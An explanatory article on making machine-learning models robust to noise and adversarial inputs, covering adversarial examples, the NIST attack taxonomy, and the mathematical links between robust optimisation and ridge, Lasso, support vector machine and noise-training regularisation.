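# Robust optimisation, regularisation and outlier detection against noisy and adversarial inputs in machine learning

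## What makes a prediction sensitive to noise or to an attacker?

Machine learning builds a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The resulting program, called a model, is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Many models are classifiers, which take an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, compute a score for each possible label, and output the label with the highest score. A classifier that labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly can still change its answer when a camera adds grain or someone deliberately alters the pixels. It can also make mistakes because some of its training examples were bad. Robust optimisation, regularisation and outlier detection are three families of methods for making these failures rarer.

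### Basic terms

The loss is a number that is large when the model's scores favour the wrong label and small when they favour the right one. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples, called the training data. Test data are labelled examples not used in training. Clean accuracy, usually just called accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly.

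A perturbation, δ, is a change added to an input, whether by chance or by an attacker. A norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) for an input with d values. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every pixel in an image to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. An ℓ2 budget of 1 would instead allow, for example, one grey-scale pixel to change from black to white if no other pixel changed.

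Budgets are kept small so that a person would give the altered image the same label as the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image already discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Budgets in common use are somewhat larger than 1/255.

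An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit on the size of the change (the budget), so that the model gets it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may miss damaging perturbations that a stronger one would find.

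### Noise, evasion and poisoning

Random noise, such as sensor grain, distortion from a bad microphone or typing errors, does not depend on the model's parameters, and a designer can usually describe it with a probability distribution. Deliberate interference needs a different description because the attacker chooses the change based on its expected effect.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for deliberate interference. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning attacks occur during training, and in data poisoning the attacker adds or alters training examples. In an early case from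 2008, attackers fed a spam filter training emails that were labelled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. The taxonomy excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as those caused by random noise.

NIST divides attackers' goals into three types: making the model useless to everyone (an availability breakdown), forcing particular wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and extracting private information about the training data or the model. Evasion serves the second goal, while poisoning can serve either of the first two.

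An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the training data, the architecture and the settings, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues study them to test a system against the worst case. They also count adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, as white-box. Even in the black-box setting, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get past an image classifier. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change in a particular case, by how much, and with what knowledge.

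Norm bounds cover only some of the changes real attackers make. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. Cropping can change most of an image's pixels greatly, which puts the result far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so good robust accuracy at that budget gives no assurance against cropping.

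### A worked example with 3,072 weights

A linear classifier can illustrate the difference between noise and an attack. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 input values. The classifier multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and every input value may change by 8/255, or about 0.031.

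A perturbation shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product has size 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.00031, and only its sign can vary.

If each sign is chosen by a fair coin toss, about half the products raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.00031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. If an attacker chooses the signs to match the weights, every product moves the score in the same direction, and the shift is 0.00031 × 3,072, or about 0.96. This is about 55 (√3,072) times the standard deviation under random noise, although the attacker and the noise change each value by the same amount.

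Suppose the image has a score of 0.3. Random signs would overturn the answer only if they produced a shift 17 standard deviations from the average, which has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. An engineer could test a billion noisy copies of the image and would see no error. An attacker could overturn the same answer with about 31% of the budget, a change of some 2.5 brightness steps per value. Surviving noise is therefore little evidence that a model will survive an attack, because a noise test samples typical directions and practically never hits the harmful one.

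Goodfellow and colleagues show that, with n weights of average size m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n even though no single value moves by more than ε. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, and the weights are of equal size, the shift is typically only about εm√n. The worst-case shift is therefore larger by a factor of √n, which is 10 for an input of 100 values and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

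*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures sensitivity by the ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. It proves that for a linear classifier, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times longer than this distance to change the label. In the example above, the distance is 0.54, so a random perturbation would typically need a length of around 30. The paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary's curvature is small enough. It defines curvature through the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For purely random noise the condition is strict, since with 3,072 input values the ball's radius must be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless report that their estimates fit the deep networks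 they tested.

Their paper also covers attackers with partial control, who can search for the worst perturbation only within a random set of m directions. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With 1% of the directions, the perturbation is about 10 times that distance, which would still be hard to see in many images. An attacker restricted this much can therefore keep much of the advantage over random noise.

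### From robust statistics to adversarial examples

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber asked how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when most of them follow a bell curve and a small fraction could come from anywhere. The mean does badly here. If ninety-nine readings are 10 and one is a million, the mean is about 10,010, while the median is still 10. Vepakomma explains in *Robustness in train and test time* that a single malicious value can drag the mean any distance, whereas a small fraction of such values can move the median only a little way along the ranking of the good ones. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of any one reading. He justified it by its performance under the worst contamination of a stated size.

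Worst-case reasoning was also used in decision theory, where Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others made robust optimisation a practical tool for engineering and planning. The user specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the values the data might take, and seeks a solution that remains acceptable for all of them. Much of this research showed when a computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently.

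Vassilev and colleagues trace early security research on evasion to 1988 and to two 2004 papers, which showed that spammers could defeat linear spam filters. They credit two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, an effective general attack that uses the gradient. The gradient lists how fast the loss, or a score, changes as each input value changes. Training uses gradients to adjust parameters, but an attacker can use them to adjust the input.

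One of these groups, Biggio and colleagues, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They simulated attackers with progressively more knowledge and more power to alter the file, and found the detectors easy to evade. The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make an image classifier output a wrong label in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and it was usually too small to notice.

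Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassify 4.3% of the digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065, less than a quarter as large, made it misclassify all of them. They also tested the adversarial examples made for each model on their other models. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, so an attacker who cannot see a model may be able to fool it with examples made for a substitute, but not reliably.

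In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. People had first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with small pockets of error scattered between the training examples. Designers favour nearly linear networks because they are easier to train, but a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs has the same weakness as the 3,072-weight score. The fast gradient sign method exploits this by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moving each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, this single step gave a network an error rate of 89.4%. Training the network on random noise of the same size lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training it on the attack's own output, an early form of adversarial training, lowered it to 17.9%.

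A linear shortcut can succeed even when the network is not linear. Many networks are built from linear pieces joined at bends, and if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many pieces, and that paths in the attack direction tend to cross significantly more of them than paths in random directions. This refutes the strict version of the explanation. A looser version may still hold, because the arithmetic for linear scores remains correct and a function with many small bends can still climb fairly steadily. It is less clear how much of a deep network's weakness this looser version explains.

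Vepakomma offers a rough calculation that relies less on linearity. A standard image network gives a photograph of a hog a 99.6% probability of being a hog, but on this estimate that confidence rests on a small part of what the network computes. Just before its final decision, the network has reduced the photograph to a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the component that supports "hog" has only about 1/25 of the vector's length. The adversarial perturbation is about 1/64 the size of the photograph. If the network's layers magnify relative changes by a little over 2.5, this perturbation can cancel the evidence for "hog", provided it points in the right direction.

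Three methods can reduce this sensitivity. Robust optimisation chooses the parameters that minimise the worst loss over a stated set of possible data changes. Regularisation adds a penalty or a training procedure that favours simpler or less sensitive models. Outlier detection scores each data point by how far it departs from the bulk of the data, and discards or flags those that score too high.

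## How does robust optimisation work, and when is it the same as regularisation?

Robust optimisation replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the worst loss over a set of possible data changes. For n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and parameters w, it solves

min over w, max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in U:  Σᵢ loss(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The inner maximum finds the most harmful changes for a given w, and the outer minimum finds the w with the lowest worst-case loss. The designer must choose the uncertainty set U. One natural choice lets each δᵢ be any perturbation within a budget ε, and another makes the whole training set share a single budget. This choice largely determines whether robust optimisation is the same as ordinary regularisation.

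This problem leaves out probabilities partly because that makes it faster to solve. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) used 300 months of past returns to choose portfolios from ten assets, aiming for a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. Solving the exact problem, which includes that probability, took about 5.2 hours for eight portfolios. When they replaced the probability with uncertainty sets, they solved 600 versions in under ten minutes. The exact method reduced the probability of a loss by at most about 2–3% compared with the robust methods. When they changed every past return by a random amount of up to 2%, at least one of their three robust methods always beat the exact one.

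### The worst perturbation of a linear score

For a linear model, the inner maximum has a simple formula. The score is w·x, the sum of the products wⱼxⱼ, so a perturbation δ shifts it by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, as in the earlier example with 3,072 weights, the worst shift is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm, ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker shifts the score most by changing only the input value with the largest absolute weight.

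The worst shift is always ε times some norm of the weights. Mathematicians call this norm the dual of the one that measures the perturbation, and define it as

‖w‖∗ = the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and the ℓ2 norm is its own.

The formula for scores also extends to losses. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any convex loss of a linear score, the worst perturbation pushes the score to one end of the range it can reach. In classification with labels +1 and −1, the margin is the label times the score. Common losses fall as the margin rises, so their worst-case value is the ordinary loss evaluated at the margin minus ε‖w‖∗.

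The hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1. For the input x = (1, 1) with label +1, the weights (2, −1) and (1, 0) both give a margin of 1 and a loss of zero, so ordinary training does not favour either on this example. Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2, which is the constraint ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. With the weights (2, −1), the attacker can change the input to (0.8, 1.2), which lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the loss to 0.6. With (1, 0), the attacker can only lower the score to 0.8, for a loss of 0.2, so robust optimisation selects (1, 0) over (2, −1).

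The answer also depends on the norm, as a third set of weights with the same margin shows.

| Weights | Loss without an attack | Worst loss, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | Worst loss, ℓ2 budget of 0.2 | Worst loss, ℓ1 budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good. Under the other two budgets, (0.5, 0.5) is better because it spreads the weight over both values. The way a designer measures perturbations therefore determines which weights count as large.

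### Ridge regression and the Lasso

Regression predicts a number instead of a label, and the residual is the difference between the true output and the prediction. Two popular methods, ridge regression and the Lasso, minimise the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the Lasso penalises their ℓ1 norm, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Statisticians usually justify both as ways to reduce overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then predicts badly on new data.

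In 1997 Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret found a different justification, which Bertsimas and colleagues summarise. Write the inputs as a table X with one row per example, and the outputs as a column y. An adversary may change any entries of X and y, as long as the root of the sum of the squared changes is at most λ. The robust solution then minimises

‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ√(‖w‖₂² + 1).

The 1 under the root is there because the outputs can change. If only the inputs can, the penalty is λ‖w‖₂.

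*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) gives a short proof. Changing the table by Δ changes the residuals by Δw, a vector of length at most λ‖w‖₂, so the error cannot rise by more than that. The adversary achieves the full rise by making Δw point the same way as the existing residuals. To do this, it moves each example along w by an amount proportional to its residual, so the examples the model fits worst move furthest.

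The Lasso corresponds to a different set, in which the adversary may change each column of X separately by a vector of ℓ2 length at most λ. Each column holds one feature, such as the blood pressure of every patient. Bertsimas and colleagues report a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that the penalty for this set is λ‖w‖₁. This also explains why the Lasso gives some features zero weight. A feature is useful only if it correlates with what the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If a change of length λ can cancel that correlation, the feature might be worthless in the worst case, so the robust solution gives it no weight.

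These results use the root of the summed squares, while standard ridge regression and the standard Lasso use the summed squares themselves. Bertsimas and Copenhaver follow the usual convention of treating the two versions as equivalent, in the sense that the same solutions appear at different values of λ. But the conversion between those values depends on the data, so one cannot read the λ from an ordinary ridge regression as the size of the disturbance that the model can withstand.

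### Support vector machines and the shared budget

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖∗,

where b is a constant added to the score. The equivalence for this method comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They assume that the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier labels all of them correctly. Their theorem is that the expression above then equals the worst total hinge loss, with no penalty at all, when an adversary can move the training inputs subject to

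‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

The proof fixes w and b and bounds the adversary's gain from both sides.

1. Because the data are non-separable, the classifier gets at least one training example wrong. The hinge loss of that example is already above zero, so it rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. An adversary who spends the whole budget on this example lowers its margin by c‖w‖∗, and the total loss rises by c‖w‖∗.
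2. Suppose the adversary splits the budget into shares c₁, …, cₙ. The margin of example i falls by at most cᵢ‖w‖∗, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. Adding up the examples, the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗.
3. The two bounds agree, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖∗. This is true for every w and b, so the two problems have the same solutions.

Only the first step needs non-separable data. Suppose the training set is the single point (1, 1) with label +1, and the weights are (2, 2), so the score is 4. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower the score to 3.2, where the hinge loss is still zero, yet the penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. When the data are separable, the penalty is only an upper limit on the harm the adversary can do. Separable data are common because many support vector machines map the inputs into a much larger feature space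 and draw the linear boundary there. With the Gaussian kernel, one of the most widely used mappings, the mapped data are always separable, and Xu and colleagues get only the upper limit.

The shared budget is the important part of the theorem. If every example may instead move by ε at the same time, the objective becomes

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗),

and the penalty is now inside each hinge. An example with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖∗ contributes nothing, so if all the examples are that far from the boundary, nothing pushes the weights to shrink. If many examples are close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, each of them adds its own ε‖w‖∗. An ordinary penalty does neither of these things, since its strength is the same whatever the margins are.

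Letting every example move can also be far too cautious. Xu and colleagues point out that if each of n examples may move separately by up to c, the budget they previously shared, the total disturbance can reach nc. The effective penalty can then be n times as heavy, or 10,000 times with 10,000 training examples. They cite experiments in which the ordinary penalty often did better than this kind of robust classifier when the disturbance was noise. The case is different when an attacker alters every input, because a shared budget would have to be 10,000ε to cover a perturbation of ε on each of 10,000 examples, and someone choosing c for its accuracy on clean data has no reason to pick that value.

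Xu and colleagues also use the equivalence to choose the penalty. The standard ℓ2 penalty corresponds to disturbances of the same size in every direction. If some features are noisier than others, the uncertainty set should be wider along those features. Rescaling all features to equal variance, which is common, has roughly this effect. If the designer knows the distribution of the noise, c can be set so that the total disturbance stays below it with, say, 95% probability. Practitioners usually choose c by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data.

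Xu and colleagues use the same view to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, almost every test point has its own training point nearby with the same label, and the penalty bounds the extra loss caused by the small distance between them. Unlike the usual arguments, their proof needs no measure of how complicated the family of classifiers is. But it needs enough data to fill the small cells that make up the input space, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input.

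### Where no penalty gives the same answer

Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out when a robust regression problem equals a penalised one, and the exceptions include the case most relevant to attacks. Suppose every entry of X may change by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget on every example. The adversary can increase the size of each residual rᵢ by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case error is

√( Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)² ).

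This exceeds the ordinary error by √n · ε‖w‖₁ if all residuals have the same size, and by close to ε‖w‖₁ if one residual is far larger than the rest. With 10,000 examples, the strength of the penalty can vary by a factor of 100, depending on the relative sizes of the residuals. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that these two bounds cannot be tightened. They also give examples in which no penalty weight makes the penalised problem share a solution with the robust one.

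The equivalence holds again if the error is the sum of the absolute residuals. Every example's error then rises by ε‖w‖₁ regardless of its residual, so the total penalty is nε‖w‖₁. The equivalence also holds if the error is the largest absolute residual. For errors measured in the ℓp norm and table changes measured entry by entry in the ℓq norm, the two problems are equivalent if and only if p is 1, q or infinity. One formula in the paper contradicts this rule by deriving the elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties, from an entry-by-entry limit with p = 2 and q = ∞. Limiting the change to each column instead, as for the Lasso, gives the intended result.

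### Adversarially trained linear regression

Ribeiro and colleagues study this exceptional case, with squared errors and a separate budget for each example. By the dual-norm formula, the robust objective is the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)². Multiplying out the square gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖∗².

The middle term penalises the weights, with a strength that depends on the size of the model's current errors. This dependence explains most of what is unusual about the method.

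The mean absolute error does not depend on the weights when all outputs are positive, the features average zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. No residual is then negative, so their mean is just the mean output. Ribeiro and colleagues show that under these conditions, training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives a Lasso solution for some penalty weight, and training against ℓ2 perturbations gives a ridge solution. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from the Lasso and from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable as the penalty and the perturbation budget varied. The one visible difference between ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training is that adversarial training sets every weight to exactly zero once the budget is large enough, while ridge regression only shrinks them.

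When a model has more weights than training examples, many choices of weights usually fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Theorists study it because large models often predict well despite fitting their training data perfectly. Adversarial training produces the minimum-norm interpolator exactly for every budget up to a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues can compute from the data. Ridge regression approaches the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm only as its penalty goes to zero.

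They explain the threshold with a single training example, where y = 1 and x has length 1. The best weights are some multiple a of x, and the worst error is |1 − a| + ε|a|. If ε is below 1, raising a from 0 towards 1 reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second, so the best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit. If ε is above 1, the best choice is a = 0. Ridge regression with penalty weight λ would give a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls gradually as λ grows. The absolute value causes the jump because it penalises even a tiny error in proportion to its size, while squaring makes the penalty for a tiny error almost zero.

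Below the threshold, adversarial training offers nothing beyond the minimum-norm fit. In simulations with 60 examples, the threshold rose with the number of features, which suggests that minimum-norm models become more robust as features are added. But this depends on which norm is minimised. For a minimum-ℓ2-norm model under an ℓ∞ attack, the upper bound that Ribeiro and colleagues prove on the added error grows with the square root of the number of features. They note that earlier work found such models become more vulnerable as features are added.

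The choice of budget is where the method has a practical advantage. Suppose each output is a linear function of the input plus random noise. The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires a penalty weight proportional to the size of the noise, which the user rarely knows. In adversarial training the penalty already scales with the model's errors, so the size of the noise cancels. With ξ for the vector of noise values, the guarantee for ℓ∞ perturbations needs

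ε > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞ / ‖ξ‖₁,

and doubling the noise doubles both the top and the bottom. For bell-curve noise, a budget proportional to √(log d / n) is enough, where d is the number of features. The resulting limit on the prediction error is of the same order as the Lasso's. An existing method called the square-root Lasso has the same advantage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on genetic data from wheat, with randomly drawn numbers in place of the unknown noise. The result was about as accurate as a Lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation. The guarantee applies to prediction error on the training inputs without an attacker, so it is little help in choosing the best budget for resisting an attack. In their experiments, the training budget that worked best was not always the budget used in the test.

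### Letting the whole distribution change

Distributionally robust optimisation lets the distribution of the data change, whereas the uncertainty sets so far move individual training points. Some versions change the proportions of known groups in the data, while the version closest to ordinary regularisation moves probability between possible data values. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) measures this change with the Wasserstein distance. If the training set is pictured as n piles of earth, each with weight 1/n, the distance to another distribution is the least work needed to reshape the piles into it, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the training data, and training minimises the worst expected loss over that set.

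Suppose that the inputs can take any value, that the outputs cannot change, and that the slope of the loss never exceeds L. For linear regression the problem then becomes

minimise over w:  mean training loss + ρL‖w‖∗.

The argument resembles the one for support vector machines. Moving an input by a distance t changes the prediction by at most t‖w‖∗ and the loss by at most Lt‖w‖∗, where L is the limit on the loss's slope. The average distance is at most ρ, so the expected loss rises by at most ρL‖w‖∗. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a tiny fraction of one data point's weight very far away, to where the loss is steepest. Huber's loss grows in proportion to the error beyond a threshold k, so its slope limit is k and the penalty is ρk‖w‖∗. The squared error has no slope limit, so this result does not cover it.

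If outputs can change as well, and changes to them are weighted the same as changes to inputs, the penalty becomes the dual norm of the longer vector (w, −1). In the ℓ2 norm this is √(‖w‖₂² + 1), the same expression El Ghaoui and Lebret found. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularisation implicitly assumes no uncertainty in the outputs, which they find counterintuitive.

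Because a distributional adversary can split a data point, the equivalence with regularisation also no longer requires non-separable data. For the earlier point (1, 1) with weights (2, 2), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 added no loss, although the penalty was 0.8. A distributional adversary could move 1% of the point's weight by 20 in each coordinate, to (−19, −19), keeping the average movement at 0.2. The hinge loss there is 77, which adds 0.77 to the expected loss. Moving smaller fractions further, with the same average movement, brings the total arbitrarily close to 0.8.

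This also shows a weakness in the interpretation, because few real data sets contain values that could be anywhere. A pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, for example, cannot be −19. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues can restrict the inputs to a realistic range, and the problem can still be solved efficiently for losses made of straight pieces, but it generally no longer reduces to a simple norm penalty. An ordinary penalty is therefore exact if inputs can take any value, which is rather unrealistic, and cautious if they are limited to a realistic range.

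The radius ρ is also hard to justify in high dimensions. Ideally, the set would be large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, but the radius needed for this shrinks only like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples and d input values. With ten input values and a million examples, that factor is still about 0.28. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite later work showing that the best radius for large n shrinks like n^(−1/2), a factor of 0.001 in this example, even though the set is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably.

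### How precisely can data determine the worst-case risk?

A transport cost can also describe an attacker with a separate budget for each input, if the cost is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use this cost to study how close the adversarial risk calculated from n training examples is to the risk for the true distribution. Adversarial risk here means the lowest worst-case error that any classifier could achieve.

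With a strict budget, the risk can change abruptly. In one example, three classes, each a single point, lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1. All three points can reach (0, 0), where the classifier can only guess, so the risk is 2/3. If the third point moves left by any amount, it can no longer be confused with the others, and the risk drops to 1/3. An estimate from data cannot be reliable in such a case, because tiny errors in the data can double or halve it.

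Kim and Kwon therefore replace the strict budget with a gradual cost, such as (distance/ε)^p with p above 1, which approaches the strict budget as p grows. For these costs they prove two central limit theorems, which describe the random error of the estimated risk when n is large. In the first, the estimate varies around its own average in a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n, but that average may differ from the true risk. The second removes this possible bias, but only for a version of the problem in which random noise blurs the data. Both theorems require the auxiliary function that determines the bell curve's width to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes under some conditions on the data, but have to assume it for more classes.

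They also give an upper bound on how much worse a classifier trained on n examples can be than the best possible one. If each input has d values, with d at least three, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so halving the bound would take 2^3,072 times as much data. A related bound depends on the effective dimension of the data instead of d, and could be much tighter if real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Both bounds apply to classifiers of any form, so they can't be used to predict how well a particular neural network will do.

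## What does regularisation do for a neural network's sensitivity?

In a linear model, the weights are the gradient of the score, so a penalty on their size limits the effect of every perturbation. A neural network passes the input through several layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear activation function to every result. The gradient therefore differs from one input to the next, and a penalty on the weights controls it only indirectly.

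### Training with random noise

One common way to regularise a network is to add fresh random noise to each training input every time the network sees it. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this acts as a penalty on the network's gradients. Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and a squared error. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η² for each input value, with no correlation between values. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

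y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Now subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, as do products of two different noise values, while each ξᵢ² averages to η². Ignoring higher powers of η, the average squared error is

(y − t)² + η² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + η² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

The middle term penalises the squared gradient. The last term can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty, but Bishop shows that it drops out near the best fit. (The extra factor of ½ on this term in his paper therefore makes no difference.) With a squared error, the best output at each x is the average of the targets there, and small noise shifts this optimum only by order η². The average of y − t is then also of order η², so the whole term is of order η⁴. Individual errors can still be large, provided they average out at each x.

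The result therefore requires small noise, plenty of data, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and training that has come close to the optimum. For a linear model the second derivatives are zero, and training with noise is ridge regression with a penalty of η²‖w‖₂².

In the earlier classifier with 3,072 weights, noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 gives a penalty of about 0.0003, the average squared shift in the score. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size gives a squared shift of 0.93, 3,072 times as much. This helps explain why training on noise did so little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network from the attack.

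Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Bishop's penalty for a yes-or-no output is then proportional to the squared gradient of the probability y, divided by y(1 − y). If the network computes y from a score a with the logistic function, this equals y(1 − y)‖∇a‖₂². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the network gives both labels equal probability and about 0.001 when it gives one of them 99.9%. Training with noise thus does little to limit how steeply the score changes with the input where the network is confident. That is reasonable for noise, which rarely overturns a confident answer, but an attacker could still overturn one with a small, deliberately chosen change to the input.

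### What each penalty controls

Weight decay applies the ridge penalty to all of a network's weights. A deep network's gradient depends on the product of its layers' matrices, so smaller weights usually mean smaller gradients, though the two are only loosely related. The network's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, and its size can be measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports an experiment on MNIST in which weight decay reduced this size from 32.9 to 4.6, while clean accuracy rose from 98.9% to 99.2%.

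A penalty can also act on the derivatives directly. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term that depends on the Jacobian. They wanted better predictions on new data, on the grounds that a small change in an input should not change the output. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a gradient, and it is "double" here because training has to differentiate a quantity that is already a gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a version of this penalty as a defence. They minimised

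loss + λ‖∇ₓ loss‖₂²,

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

These derivative penalties act only at the training inputs, whereas a limit on the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, because the constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a single layer's matrix, it is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the activation function's slope is never steeper than 1, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for the whole network. Some proofs of robustness rely on such limits. Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising each layer's constant, but Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, knew of no experiment that had tried it. The product can be far larger than the network's actual constant. For example, ten layers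 with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, although there may be no input change that every layer stretches by the full factor of 2.

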